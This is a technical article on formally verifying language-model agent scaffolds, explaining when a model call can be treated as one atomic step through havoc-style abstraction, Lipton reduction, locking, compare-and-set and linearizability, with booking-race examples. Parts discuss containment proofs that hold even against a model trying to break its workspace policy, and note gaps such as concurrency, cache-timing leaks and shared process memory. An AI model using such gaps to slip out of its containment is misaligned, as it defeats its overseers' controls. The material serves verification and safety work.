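# When a language model call can be treated as one atomic step

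## What it means to treat a model call as one step

A language model takes in text and produces more text, so by itself it cannot open a file or book a flight. A language model agent can do both because an ordinary program, the scaffold, writes the model's input, runs the commands the model returns and stops when the work is done. Many engineers call this program the harness. Since the scaffold is conventional software, people can prove theorems about it that nobody knows how to prove about the model. Many of these proofs treat each call to the model as an atomic step, meaning a step that one can reason about as if nothing else happened during it. In reality, calls take seconds or minutes, and other agents, users and threads keep working in the meantime. Whether the simplification does any harm depends on what they do and on what the proof has to establish.

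### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes a typical case, Codex CLI, which is OpenAI's coding agent for a user's own machine. The scaffold combines its instructions, a list of tools, some facts about the working directory and the user's request into one prompt, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a shell command that lists the files in a folder. If the reply is a tool call, the scaffold runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt to the model. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call. One user request can lead to hundreds of rounds. Codex sends the whole conversation each time, so no model call depends on state stored on the server.

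In each round, the scaffold reads some state, builds a prompt, calls the model and acts on the answer. Here, a model call means everything from when the scaffold sends the prompt until it receives the complete answer, even if the server sends that answer in pieces.

An agent's model call is private to it, but its reads and actions usually are not. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates an agent's context (its instructions, past tool calls and past answers) from the external state it shares with others, such as files, database tables and collaborative documents. Tool calls are the only channel between the two. Shared state is anything that two or more components can read and at least one can change. When several agents run at once, each possible order in which their steps reach the shared state is called an interleaving. Two agents that take ten steps each can interleave in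 184,756 ways, and a proof about the pair has to cover every one. Treating a model call as one step makes the proof simpler, because the other agent's actions then fall either before or after the call, never during it.

### The arbitrary return value

Because no one can specify in advance what a language model will answer, the usual approach is to assume nothing about the answer except its type. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) does this in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. It declares the model call as a method that returns an action and has no body. Dafny has no code to inspect, so it must allow for every value of the action type. Verification engineers call this havoc, which Certora's *Glossary* defines as giving variables arbitrary, nondeterministic values.

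The test case was PocketFlow, a very small agent framework. The policy allowed the agent to read files only inside a configured workspace, call only tools on an approved list, and take no more than a fixed number of steps. If the model requests a file outside the workspace, the scaffold's code has to refuse. Dafny checks that the code refuses every such request, so the proof doesn't depend on how likely the model is to make one.

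Such a result holds for any model because the verifier covers every answer the model could give. Let R be the set of runs that the real system can produce with a particular model, and let H be the set it could produce if each call could return any value of the right type. Every real answer has the right type, so R ⊆ H. Let P be the set of acceptable runs, such as those in which the agent never reads outside its workspace. The verifier proves H ⊆ P, so R ⊆ P. The argument doesn't depend on the model's training, capability or intent, so it also applies to a stronger model or one that is trying to break the policy. Random sampling makes no difference either, because each fixed choice of random numbers gives a sequence of answers already allowed in H.

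The drawback is that the proof can never rely on the model behaving well. It can show that the agent stays in its workspace, but not that the agent finishes the task or tells the truth. Certora calls this kind of replacement an overapproximation, because it includes all the real behaviours and possibly others. Proofs on an overapproximation are sound, but failed proofs are harder to interpret because the counterexample may depend on an answer that no actual model would give.

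Several other groups working on agents make nearly the same assumption. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) treats the model as a nondeterministic adversary, and describes this as the strongest position available to a method that does not look inside the model. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) treats it as a completely arbitrary function, which is slightly different because a function always gives the same answer to the same input. A scaffold that sends one prompt twice and compares the answers would then always find them equal, whereas a model that samples its answers may give two different ones. It is safer to assume an arbitrary value chosen afresh at each call, which is what "arbitrary return value" means here.

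### Four conditions

None of this yet says anything about other agents. Moon and Varshney are explicit that their formal model leaves out concurrency, timing and side channels (routes by which information escapes other than through the program's outputs). Once other components are active during the call, replacing it with an instantaneous arbitrary value relies on four conditions:

1. Nothing changes the call's inputs after it starts.
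2. The call's only effect is the value it returns.
3. The facts that the scaffold carries across the call are still true when it returns.
4. The property under proof concerns single runs, and neither secrecy nor probability.

An ordinary Codex request meets condition 1, since the prompt contains all of the model's input. A web search that the provider runs while the model is still writing its answer would violate the condition. A proof that uses only the type of the answer would still hold, because it already allows for every answer. But any claim about the model's input would fail, such as a claim that it included only files the user may read, or that a log of prompts records all of it.

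Condition 2 has a close parallel in the checking of smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that often call other contracts whose code the checker does not have. Certora's *The Methods Block* describes several stand-ins for such a call. NONDET returns an arbitrary value and changes no contract's state, so it is sound only if the real method also changes nothing. HAVOC_ALL allows the call to alter anything, so it is always sound, but in Certora's words it "obliterates all knowledge" of the state before the call. HAVOC_ECF assumes that the unknown code may change other contracts but does not come back and change the caller's own state. Similarly, whoever verifies a scaffold can either establish that the call has no side effects or allow for them and lose most of what they knew about the state. Moon and Varshney take the first course. They assume, but do not prove, that the deployed system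 has effect exclusivity, which means that every outside effect available to the agent must pass through the scaffold's checked interface.

Condition 3 holds automatically in a sequential proof. If the scaffold checked before the call that a file existed, the file still exists afterwards, because nothing else was running that could have deleted it. When other agents are running, the proof must show that the fact is stable, meaning that it stays true under every change they might make. Some designs prevent this interference. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) gives each agent its own variables and lets agents affect one another only through messages. A model call is one event on one agent, so no other agent can change that agent's variables during the call. The paper proves that its agents never deadlock, whatever the models answer.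 However, its notation treats tool calls the same way, so it does not account for a tool that edits a file another agent also uses.

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) uses a formal language that allows only one step at a time. When two agents try to act at once, a coordinator puts them in an arbitrary order, and the theorems hold for every order. A program in this language also cannot save part of the state for later use, which removes the most obvious source of out-of-date facts. These guarantees carry over to a real deployment only if its runtime executes the agents' steps one at a time.

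Condition 4 concerns the set argument, which works because P is a collection of individually acceptable runs, so any subset of an acceptable set is also acceptable. Computer scientists call such a P a trace property. Secrecy is not a trace property. Suppose a scaffold puts a secret bit in the prompt and publishes the model's one-bit answer. If the return value is arbitrary, there are four possible runs, since either secret can occur with either answer, and someone who sees the answer learns nothing about the secret. If a real model simply repeats the bit, only two of those four runs remain, (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the published answer reveals the secret.

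*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduced that term for requirements like this one, which concern a whole set of runs at once. Kestrel Institute's *Hyperproperties Project* notes that refining a secure system can make it insecure, because a hyperproperty that holds for a set of runs may not hold for its subsets. Probability is also lost, because H records which answers are possible but not how often they occur.

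A similar problem arises with shared objects in concurrent programs. The standard correctness criterion for these objects is linearizability, which requires each operation to appear to take effect at one instant. *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (2019) points out that linearizability preserves trace properties but need not preserve secrecy or the probabilities of outcomes.

Secrecy can still be proved for agents, but it takes more work. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) still treats the model as an unknown oracle. It shows that drawing an oracle at random and then running a deterministic interpreter gives the same distribution of results as the paper's probabilistic account of the language. Proving secrecy required a separate theorem about distributions, with labels on every value to track where it came from.

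### The call alone, and the call with its surroundings

"Is the model call atomic?" can mean two things, and people who disagree about the answer may be answering different questions. One is whether the call by itself behaves like a single step. The other is whether the read before it, the call, and the write after it behave like a single step together. This loop separates them:

```
1  while the trip has no flight:
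2      date   = store.read("trip date")
3      prompt = build_prompt(task, date)
4      answer = call_model(prompt)
5      if answer.date == date:
6          book_flight(answer)
```

Suppose we want to prove that every flight the scaffold books has the date in the store at the moment of booking. If nothing else is running, the proof is easy and holds for any model, because line 5 rejects every answer with a different date, whatever line 4 returns.

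*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) describes a case with a second agent that fits this loop. The flight agent reads 14 June from the shared record. While its model is drafting the reservation, the user moves the trip to 21 June through another agent. The flight agent then books 14 June. Line 5 doesn't catch the error because it compares the answer with the scaffold's own copy of the date, which is also 14 June.

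The call on line 4 is atomic, but lines 2 to 6 together are not. The call's prompt never changed and its only effect was the answer, so other components would observe the same behavior whether it took ten seconds or no time at all. Even if it took no time, the user's change could still arrive after line 2 and before line 6, and the booking would be for the wrong day. A slow model makes this error much more likely, but the proof would be invalid even with a fast one.

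Conditions 1 and 3 are awkwardly connected, because the frozen prompt that makes the call look atomic also makes the answer rest on old information. Lyu and colleagues point out that once a read returns, its value stays unchanged in the agent's context, and later reasoning keeps using it even after the real value has changed. Security researchers call the resulting gap time of check to time of use. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the interval from t_c, when an agent observes a web page, to t_u, when its action reaches the page, and the model call takes up most of that interval. Reading the date again just before line 5 would shorten the gap but not close it. Closing it requires either making the comparison and the booking one indivisible operation or preventing the date from changing between them.

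Older theory has tests for both questions. Lipton reduction treats several steps as one if swapping neighbouring steps of different components leaves the result unchanged. Linearizability applies to single operations on a shared object, so it is mostly relevant to the call alone.

### Key-value caches and prefix caches

The call can also depend on shared state that is not visible to the scaffold. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes two lists of numbers in every attention layer, a key and a value, which every later token uses to draw on the earlier text. In the usual design, these numbers depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the server can store them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them for each new token. A prefix cache keeps this data after the call ends and reuses it when a new prompt begins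 with the same tokens, up to the first difference. Bolin reports that Codex depends heavily on this reuse, because with cache hits the computation needed for sampling over a conversation grows linearly instead of quadratically. To preserve these hits, Codex adds new messages at the end where it can and avoids editing earlier ones. A correct cache changes how fast an answer arrives but not its content. However, an inference server often handles requests from many tenants (separate customers or users), and if they share a prefix cache, one tenant's requests can affect how quickly another's run.

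In practice, the conditions for treating a call as one step fail in different places. Web pages change while a browser agent's model is still generating, and some tools act before the model has finished its answer. Agents also interfere with one another in a shared Kubernetes cluster (a group of machines managed by the same software), in a code repository and in the memory store of ByteDance's agent application deer-flow. Inside the call, a faulty cache can supply one request with data from another, and cache timing can reveal what another tenant has sent. A model that runs in the scaffold's own process shares memory with the code that is supposed to contain it.

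## Lipton reduction: moving other components' steps out of the way

Suppose another agent's step occurs partway through a sequence of steps. A proof can still treat the sequence as one step if the same result could have come about with the other agent's step before or after the whole sequence. Richard Lipton turned this idea into a theorem in 1975. It lets a proof merge several steps of a concurrent program into one atomic step if they can swap places with other components' steps in the required directions.

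### Movers

These definitions follow *Pretending Atomicity* (Lamport and Schneider, 1989). A state gives the value of every variable and the line each component will run next. An action α is a set of pairs of states, where (t, u) ∈ α means running α in state t can produce state u. If α has no pair starting with t, it is blocked in t. The action αβ runs α and then β.

- An action ρ is a right mover if, for every action α of another component, whenever ρα can lead from t to u, αρ can also lead from t to u.
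- An action λ is a left mover if, for every action α of another component, whenever αλ can lead from t to u, λα can also lead from t to u.
- A both-mover is both of these, and a non-mover is neither.

The names are based on time running from left to right. A right mover can be moved after another component's next step, and a left mover can be moved before another component's previous step.

Acquiring an ordinary blocking lock is a right mover but not a left mover. If agent A acquires the lock and agent B then takes a step, B can't acquire or release the lock in that step because A holds it, so A could have acquired it after B's step with the same result. But if B releases the lock and A then acquires it, the opposite order is impossible. Releasing a lock is a left mover, because A held the lock during B's preceding step, so that step didn't involve the lock and A could have released it earlier.

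If every component accesses a variable only while holding a particular lock, then reads and writes of that variable are both-movers, because no neighbouring step of another component can involve the variable while the lock is held. Actions on a component's own variables are both-movers even without a lock, because no other component accesses those variables.

### The theorem

Take a block of steps S₁; S₂; …; Sₖ in one component. Lipton's theorem has three conditions, for some position i:

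1. The steps before Sᵢ are right movers.
2. The steps after Sᵢ are left movers.
3. From any state inside the block, it is possible to reach the end by running only the block's own steps.

Merging the block into a single atomic step then doesn't change whether the program is partially correct or whether it is deadlock-free. A program is partially correct if, whenever it ends, it ends in an acceptable state. It is deadlock-free if it never reaches a point where work remains but no step can run.

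Sᵢ can be any kind of action, and is often called the commit step. Flanagan and Freund (2024), in *Mover Logic*, write the allowed pattern as R\*[N]L\*, which stands for any number of right movers, at most one non-mover and any number of left movers. Both-movers fit anywhere. The proof rearranges a run by swapping neighbours. With R and L for the block's movers, X for its commit step, and E₁ and E₂ for steps of other components, it goes like this:

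```
R   E1  X   E2  L     the run as it happened
E1  R   X   E2  L     R moves right past E1
E1  R   X   L   E2    L moves left past E2
```

Each swap leads to the same state as before, so the last line ends in the same state as the first. The block now runs without interruption, and X has stayed in place.

### The model call as a both-mover

If a model call can return any value of the right type, it is an action M that puts some such value into the agent's `answer` variable and moves the agent to its next line. Let β be any step of another component, which cannot read or write this agent's own variables. Suppose M returns a, and running M and then β leads from state t to state u. Since β does not depend on `answer`, it could have run first with the same effect, and M could then have returned the same a, again leading to u. The same argument works when β runs first, so M is a both-mover.

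A real call consists of at least two events, sending the prompt and receiving the answer, but both involve only the agent's own variables, so the theorem lets us merge them into one step. We could not merge them this way if a tool edited a shared file during the call, because M would then write something that β might read.

It follows that a block with at most one access to shared variables can count as atomic, a rule of thumb that Lamport and Schneider call the single-action rule. A scaffold that reads one shared record and then calls the model fifty times, touching nothing else that is shared, has performed one atomic step. The rule no longer applies if the scaffold accesses shared data a second time.

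### Two agents and five seats

Two booking agents, A and B, run the same code against a store that says there are 5 seats left:

```
1  n      = store.read("seats")           # non-mover
2  prompt = build_prompt(task, n)         # both-mover
3  answer = call_model(prompt)            # both-mover
4  if answer == "sell" and n > 0:         # both-mover
5      tickets = tickets + 1              # both-mover
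6      store.write("seats", n - 1)        # non-mover
```

Each agent keeps its own `tickets` count, starting at 0. We want to prove that whenever neither agent is partway through this code, the seats in the store plus the tickets sold by the two agents add up to 5.

Line 1 is a non-mover because the other agent may write the same record. If A reads the record before B changes it from 5 to 4, A has n = 5, and if A reads it afterward, A has n = 4. For the same reason, B's write on line 6 cannot move past A's read in either direction. The block therefore has two non-movers with the model call between them, so the theorem does not apply.

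Its conditions are sufficient rather than necessary, so a block that fails them may still be correct. This one isn't:

| Step | Seats in store | Tickets sold |
|---|---|---|
| A reads 5 | 5 | 0 |
| B reads 5 | 5 | 0 |
| A's model answers "sell" and A sells a ticket | 5 | 1 |
| B's model answers "sell" and B sells a ticket | 5 | 2 |
| A writes 4 | 4 | 2 |
| B writes 4 | 4 | 2 |

The total is now 6, and the store offers a seat that does not exist. If the agents had run one after the other, the total would be 3. We can't rearrange the run to bring B's steps together after A's, because B's read would have to move to the right, past A's write, and would then return 4.

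The two reads and two writes can interleave in six orders. If both models answer "sell", the total is correct in the two orders where one agent finishes before the other starts, and the other four orders lose an update.

### Holding a lock across the call

The simplest repair is to acquire a lock before line 1 and release it after line 6, or after line 4 if there is no sale. If every component that uses `seats` takes the same lock, the read and the write become both-movers. The block then fits the pattern, with a right mover followed by both-movers and a left mover. A sells a seat and writes 4, and only then can B read 4 and write 3.

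Every writer has to take the lock. If a clerk's web form updates `seats` without it, the agents' accesses become non-movers again. A dashboard that only reads `seats` can skip the lock, though. The agent's write becomes a non-mover, because the dashboard may read just before or after it, but the agent's read stays a both-mover, since nobody else can write while the agent holds the lock. The reduction still applies because it allows one non-mover.

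An agent that needs several records can take several locks, as long as it acquires none after releasing its first. Database engineers call this two-phase locking, and Cohen and Lamport (1998) use it in *Reduction in TLA* as an example of a transaction that can be treated as a single step under their version of the theorem. Whether the agent takes one lock or several, other agents that need the records must wait for the entire model call.

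### Validating the early read

A second approach lets both agents read the variable and work out a new value at the same time, then has each write its result with compare-and-set. This indivisible operation writes the new value only if the variable still holds the value the agent read, and reports whether it wrote.

```
repeat:
    n      = store.read("seats")
    answer = call_model(build_prompt(task, n))
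    if answer != "sell" or n == 0: stop
until store.compare_and_set("seats", n, n - 1)
tickets = tickets + 1
```

The read still looks like a non-mover, and so does a successful compare-and-set. *A Calculus of Atomic Actions* (Elmas, Qadeer and Tasiran, 2009) shows how to remove the first non-mover, the read, using a shared counter as its example. It separates the last, successful pass through the loop from the failed ones, then replaces the read with a step that gives n an arbitrary value. This is an overapproximation, so anything proved about the new program also holds for the old one. A wrong guess is harmless because the comparison rejects it. The paper also replaces each failed comparison with a step that does nothing.

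Now everything before the successful compare-and-set concerns only the agent's own variables. The block has one non-mover, so the theorem applies, and the sale becomes a single action that subtracts 1 from the number currently in the store. Suppose both agents read 5. A changes 5 to 4, and B's attempt to change 5 to 4 fails because the store already holds 4. B has to read again and call its model a second time before it changes 4 to 3.

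This argument suits model calls well, because a proof that already allows every answer from the model is no weaker when the number in the prompt is arbitrary too. The check that n is positive still guarantees that a seat is available, because the comparison establishes that n equals the real seat count at the moment of sale. If the agent stops without selling, however, nothing validates n, so this abstraction is not enough to prove that the agent stopped because the seats had run out.

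A failed pass must have no outside effects, because the proof depends on treating it as if it did nothing. An agent that emails the customer before the comparison would violate this requirement. The comparison also detects changes only to the values it checks. If the prompt included a price and another component changed it during the call, the sale could go through at the old price. Storing the seats and the price in one record with a version number, and comparing the version, would detect a change to either.

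### Declaring an interruption point

Another option is to use two atomic steps instead of one. Flanagan and Freund mark the boundary with a `yield`, an annotation that has no effect when the program runs but shows the verifier where other components may act. Each stretch between yields must fit the pattern by itself. Their logic reports an error if two non-movers occur with no yield between them.

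Putting a yield after line 3 of the original code satisfies this rule, because the read falls on one side and the write on the other, but it doesn't fix the bug. The proof now fails in a different place. The fact that n equals the seat count is not stable at the yield, so the code after the yield may not rely on it. Fixing the bug requires removing the write of n − 1. The agent can instead use one indivisible database operation that subtracts 1 if any seats remain and reports whether it succeeded, and sell a ticket only on success.

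If both agents read 5, A lowers the stored count from 5 to 4 and B lowers it from 4 to 3. Neither agent waits during the calls or repeats one. If both read 1, A takes the last seat and B gets a refusal. The seat count stays correct, but the model's decision may rest on a stale read. Suppose the rule is to offer a discount only while 5 seats remain. B can read 5, decide on the discount and sell at that price when only 4 are left. The lock and the compare-and-set both prevent this if the scaffold checks the rule against n.

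### Blocks that cannot finish

Lipton's third condition, that a block can always reach its end, is easy to overlook when the block contains a model call. Lamport and Schneider show that it is necessary for deadlock freedom but not for partial correctness. Their example is a one-process program that sets x to 0 or 1 and then waits until x is 0. The mover conditions hold trivially because there are no other processes. The program gets stuck whenever it sets x to 1, but merging it into one step keeps only the completed runs, so the merged step always sets x to 0 and the deadlock disappears.

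Cohen and Lamport require less than Lipton did. A block may stay unfinished forever before its commit step, but after that step it must be able to finish. Their proof pairs each state of the real run with a state of the merged program. The paired state shows the block as not yet started until the commit step, and as complete afterwards. A block that hangs before the commit step can therefore stay "not yet started" indefinitely, but one that hangs after it would be shown as complete when it isn't.

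The position of the model call therefore matters. In the seat programs, the call comes before any change to the store, so if it never returns, there are still 5 seats and no new ticket, just as if the agent had never run. If the scaffold instead reduces the seat count, then calls the model to word the ticket, and then issues it, a call that never returns permanently leaves other agents seeing 4 seats while no ticket exists.

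A timeout on the call helps. The action M can then return an answer or a timeout error, but it still changes only the agent's own variables, so it remains a both-mover. The scaffold then needs a way to finish without the model, such as using a standard ticket text or releasing its lock without selling.

A timeout on the lock is more dangerous. Many systems let a lock expire so that a crashed holder cannot block everyone. If A's lock expires during its model call, B can acquire it and read 5. A's answer then arrives, A writes 4, and B later writes 4 too. A's accesses were both-movers only because A held the lock, and A no longer holds it. As with the flight date, checking just before the write helps only if the check and the write are one operation, so the safe design is again similar to compare-and-set.

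### Which properties survive

Partial correctness and deadlock freedom are not always enough, since many agents are meant to run indefinitely. In 1977, Thomas Doeppner extended the result to properties that must hold whenever no component is inside a merged block. The seat total is one example, because even with the lock, it is briefly 6 after an agent counts its ticket and before it updates the store.

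For a property that must hold at every moment, Lamport and Schneider add conditions on the steps around the commit step. These conditions hold automatically if those steps change nothing that the property mentions. For example, they hold for "the seat count never goes below 0" when the write is the commit step, because no other step of the agent changes the count.

Liveness properties, which require that something eventually happens, need further conditions. Lamport and Schneider describe a process that repeatedly takes and releases a semaphore, a simple kind of lock. Merging the two steps into one leaves the semaphore unchanged, so another process waiting for it can always go ahead. In the real program, the waiting process may find the semaphore taken every time it tries. Cohen and Lamport give a theorem for liveness with extra fairness conditions. In their database example, a process's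 transactions get a fair turn if that process can preempt locks that other processes hold. Without some such assumption, nothing guarantees that B ever gets the lock. The compare-and-set loop has a similar weakness, because B's update could fail every time and B would keep paying for new model calls.

Reduction does not in general preserve secrecy or probabilities either, because it matches runs one at a time.

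### Function calls and parallel work

Lipton's original theorem assumes a fixed number of threads and blocks of limited length. Real scaffolds call functions, and they often start several reads or subagents at once and wait for all of them. *Reduction for Structured Concurrent Programs* (Gangamreddypalli, Enea and Qadeer, 2026) extends reduction to programs that do both. It gives each procedure a mover type based on its body. For example, if all of a procedure's steps are right movers, the procedure is a right mover, even if it calls itself.

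Two branches s₁ and s₂ that run in parallel can also become s₁ followed by s₂ if s₁ is a left mover, or if s₂ is a right mover that cannot fail. Without the condition on failure, the sequential program could hide an error. Suppose x is 0, s₁ adds 1 to x, and s₂ fails unless x is positive. In parallel, s₂ may run first and fail, but it never fails when it runs after s₁. Left-mover procedures must also terminate when they run alone, because an endless one could hide another component's failure. A model call without a timeout in such a procedure would violate this requirement.

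One of their examples resembles what an agent does when it gathers context. A procedure reads all the cells of a shared memory in parallel, then reads them all again, and returns the result only if the two passes match. Each write increases the cell's timestamp. The proof lets a read in the first pass return the current value or any value with an older timestamp, which makes it a right mover. A read in the second pass may return the current value or any value with a newer timestamp, which makes it a left mover. An older timestamp can't equal a newer one, so if the passes match, both contain the current values. The successful scan then counts as one atomic step.

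This extends the validation argument from one number to many records. If each file had such a timestamp, an agent could use it to put a consistent view of a dozen files into its prompt. It makes only the reading atomic, so a write after the model call would still need its own check.

### What the tools check

Hawblitzel, Qadeer and Tasiran introduced the verifier Civl in *Automated and modular refinement reasoning for concurrent programs* (2015) and used it on a realistic concurrent garbage collector. The user describes each atomic action and declares its mover type. Civl turns the required swaps into logical formulas, which an automatic theorem prover checks. Civl also checks that each procedure's mover type matches its body and that the facts claimed at yield points remain true after other components' steps. According to the Civl paper *Layered Concurrent Programs*, the verifier also checks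 that there are enough yield points to make reasoning about uninterrupted stretches sound.

Gangamreddypalli and colleagues added their method to Civl and tried it on four programs. The proof files ranged from 119 lines for the memory scan to 608 for a protocol that keeps processor caches consistent, and checking took 0.4 to 5 seconds. Their paper also contains the first formal proof that Civl's reduction theory is sound.

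The user still has to invent the abstractions, such as the read that may return an older value. The 2026 implementation also does not check that left-mover procedures terminate or that right movers never fail, so the researchers checked both conditions by hand. Elmas and colleagues likewise left the programmer to check a condition about procedures finishing in their tool, QED. For a scaffold, someone therefore has to check by hand what happens when a model call after the commit step never returns.

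Mover types also depend on which actions have been declared to the verifier. Civl can check the agent's read against every declared write to `seats`, but not against undeclared writes from a nightly script or an administrator who edits the table directly. Either kind of write could make the read a non-mover even though Civl verified it as a both-mover.

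## Linearizability, and why sampling needs more

Lipton reduction needs a description of every step that other components might take. A scaffold often shares data through databases and hosted services whose internal steps its developers cannot inspect. Linearizability suits this situation better because it depends only on the requests a shared object receives and the answers it returns.

### The definition

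*Linearizability* (Herlihy and Wing, 1990) starts from a history, a list of events in the order they happened. Each operation contributes an invocation when a component starts it and a response when it returns. One operation precedes another if its response comes before the other's invocation. Two operations overlap if neither precedes the other. A sequential specification defines which histories the object may produce when operations run one at a time.

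Some operations in a history H may still be running. We may complete any of these by adding a response, and we drop the rest. H is linearizable if some sequential history S then satisfies two conditions:

1. Each component makes the same requests and gets the same answers in S as in H, and S obeys the specification.
2. If one operation precedes another in H, it also precedes it in S.

Linearizability requires that we can pick one instant for each operation, between its start and its return, so that the object would have given the same answers if every operation had happened at its chosen instant.

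This history follows one of Herlihy and Wing's examples, with times added. The object is a register, which stores one value that components can read and write.

| Operation | Starts | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| A writes 0 | 0 | 2 |
| B writes 1 | 1 | 7 |
| A reads 1 | 3 | 4 |
| C writes 0 | 5 | 8 |
| B reads 0 | 9 | 10 |

The history is linearizable, for example with instants 1, 2.5, 3.5, 6 and 9.5. If B's read had returned 1, no choice of instants would work. A had already read 1 by time 4, so B's write took effect before then. C's write started at time 5, so it must take effect after B's write, even though the two writes overlap.

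Herlihy and Wing also proved that linearizability is local, meaning that a system is linearizable if each of its objects is. For example, if the operations on a database and a file server can each be assigned suitable instants, ordering them all by time gives a sequential history for both objects together. Vendors can therefore verify their objects separately, which serializability, the usual standard for database transactions, doesn't allow.

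Locality applies only to single operations, though. Reading a record from the database and then a file from the server is still two operations, each taking effect at its own instant.

### Model calls as operations

We can treat a model service as an object with one operation, `call(prompt)`, and a specification that allows any string as the answer. If the service is stateless, no call affects another, so any choice of instants gives a legal sequential history. Every history is therefore linearizable, however long the calls take. This is a weak result, because a service that returned random letters would also be linearizable.

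The specification has to cover more if the service stores the conversation and the client sends only its new message. Suppose each call must append the new message and the model's answer, and a separate operation reads the whole conversation. Two calls overlap on a conversation of four messages. Each loads the four messages, adds two and saves six, so the second save overwrites the first. The history is not linearizable, because a later read returns six messages, but it would return eight if the calls had run one at a time in either order.

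Saving all eight messages fixes this problem. However, a stricter specification might also require each call's prompt to include every earlier message. Whichever call comes second in S would then need six stored messages in its prompt, and neither call had six.

If the model runs code in a server-side container during the call, the container's files become part of the state. All the call's reads and writes of those files must then appear to happen at one instant. They do if each container serves one call at a time and nothing else changes its files, but two calls that share a container can easily violate this requirement.

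A call that only reads can fail too. Suppose `server.conf` and `client.conf` both specify port 8000, and another agent moves them to port 9000 during the call:

| Time | Event | Port in server.conf | Port in client.conf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The call reads 8000 from server.conf | 8000 | 8000 |
| 2 | The other agent updates server.conf | 9000 | 8000 |
| 3 | The other agent updates client.conf | 9000 | 9000 |
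| 4 | The call reads 9000 from client.conf | 9000 | 9000 |

The call read 8000 for the server and 9000 for the client, but the files never held those two values at the same time. So the call could not have read both values at a single instant, even though each file is linearizable by itself.

The call still passes under the "any string" specification, because the model could have given the same answer at any time. It fails if the specification requires the prompt to show both files as they were at one moment. A proof might rely on this requirement to show that the client never appears to switch ports before the server, which is true of all three real states but false in this prompt.

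An instant can also fall in the middle of an update. If the call reads both files between times 2 and 3, it gets 9000 and 8000. Linearizability allows this, because the files did hold those values at the same time. The other agent could prevent it only by changing both files in one operation.

The call needs a snapshot scan. *Strongly Linearizable Implementations of Snapshots and Other Types* (Ovens and Woelfel, 2019) defines a scan as having to return exactly what the object contained at some point while the scan was running. Reading everything twice and comparing timestamps achieves this, but comparing only the contents does not. If the other agent switches both files to 9000, back to 8000 (client first) and to 9000 again, the call can read 8000 and 9000 on both passes. This is the ABA problem, in which a reader gets the same value twice and can't tell that it changed in between.

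### Observational refinement

Programmers use linearizable objects because they expect their programs to behave as if the objects were atomic. Filipović, O'Hearn and colleagues (2009), in *Abstraction for Concurrent Objects*, proved a precise version of this. Let ⟦P⟧(C)(s) be the set of final values that the variables of program P can have if P starts in state s and uses the concrete object C. Then C observationally refines an abstract object A if

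⟦P⟧(C)(s) ⊆ ⟦P⟧(A)(s) for every program P and starting state s.

If C is linearizable with respect to A, then C observationally refines A. The converse also holds if the program's threads can share at least one variable outside the object, because the program can use that variable to detect the order of operations that do not overlap.

The subset argument for arbitrary return values applies here too, so any bad result that is impossible with the atomic store is also impossible with a linearizable one.

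The theorem assumes that the object never calls back into the program that uses it, and that the object's data can be accessed only through its operations. A model service that calls back into the scaffold to run a tool before the original call returns would violate the first assumption. An administrator who edits the database's files directly would violate the second.

### How timing changes an average

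Observational refinement concerns which results are possible, not how often they occur. Golab, Higham and Woelfel (2011), in *Linearizable Implementations Do Not Suffice for Randomized Distributed Computation*, give an example with one register, R, which starts at 1:

```
writer:  R.write(2)
         c = fair random choice of 0 or 2
         R.write(c)

reader:  R.read()
```

To find how low the reader's value can be on average, researchers model the worst-case timing as an adversary, a scheduler that picks which component takes the next step.

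With an atomic register, the answer is 1. A read returns 1 before the first write, 2 between the two writes, and c after the second, and c is 1 on average. A scheduler that can't predict c, but sees it as soon as the writer picks it, can't do better. By then the first write has replaced the 1, so when c is 2, a read returns 2 whether it comes before or after the second write.

Now suppose we build the register from three bits, A[0], A[1] and A[2], using a linearizable method from Vidyasankar. The lowest bit set to 1 gives the value. To write v, a component sets A[v] to 1 and then clears the lower bits, working downwards. To read, it scans upwards until it finds a 1, then scans back down to 0 and returns the lowest position where it saw a 1.

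The scheduler pauses the reader between its two scans:

| Step | A[0] | A[1] | A[2] |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reader scans up and finds a 1 at A[1] | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The writer writes 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| If c = 0, the writer writes 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| If c = 2, the writer writes 2 again | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The reader then scans down. If c is 0, it finds a 1 at A[0] and returns 0. If c is 2, it finds nothing lower and returns 1. Each case happens half the time, so the average return value is 1/2.

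Both runs are linearizable. In the first, the read takes effect after the final write, and in the second it takes effect before both writes. The average falls because the read's place in the order depends on a random choice made after the read began. The scheduler uses the same schedule either way, so it doesn't need access to c.

### Strong linearizability

Golab and colleagues proposed a stricter criterion that rules this out. An implementation is strongly linearizable if there is a function f that gives every history a linearization, including histories that stop partway through, and satisfies one further condition:

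If G is an initial part of H, then f(G) is an initial part of f(H).

Once an operation has a place in the order, later events can't move it or insert another operation before it. Golab and colleagues point out that this condition applies to a whole set of histories, whereas we can check ordinary linearizability one history at a time.

The three-bit register fails the test. Let G be the history up to the random choice, when the first write has finished and the read has not. If f(G) puts the read before that write, the read must return 1, but it returns 0 when c is 0. If f(G) puts the read directly after the write, the read must return 2, which is also wrong when c is 0. If f(G) leaves the read out, the read can only come after the write, so it can't return 1, but it does when c is 2.

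Which schedulers this defeats depends on what they can see. Golab and colleagues distinguish four:

| Scheduler | Random choices it can use |
|---|---|
| Offline | All of them, including future ones |
| Strong | Those already made |
| Weak | Those already made, but it cannot step in between a component's random choice and that component's next operation |
| Oblivious | None |

With strongly linearizable objects, a strong scheduler can produce only those distributions of results that some strong scheduler could also produce with atomic objects. The researchers showed that no weaker condition guarantees this in general, and that strong linearizability is local, like ordinary linearizability.

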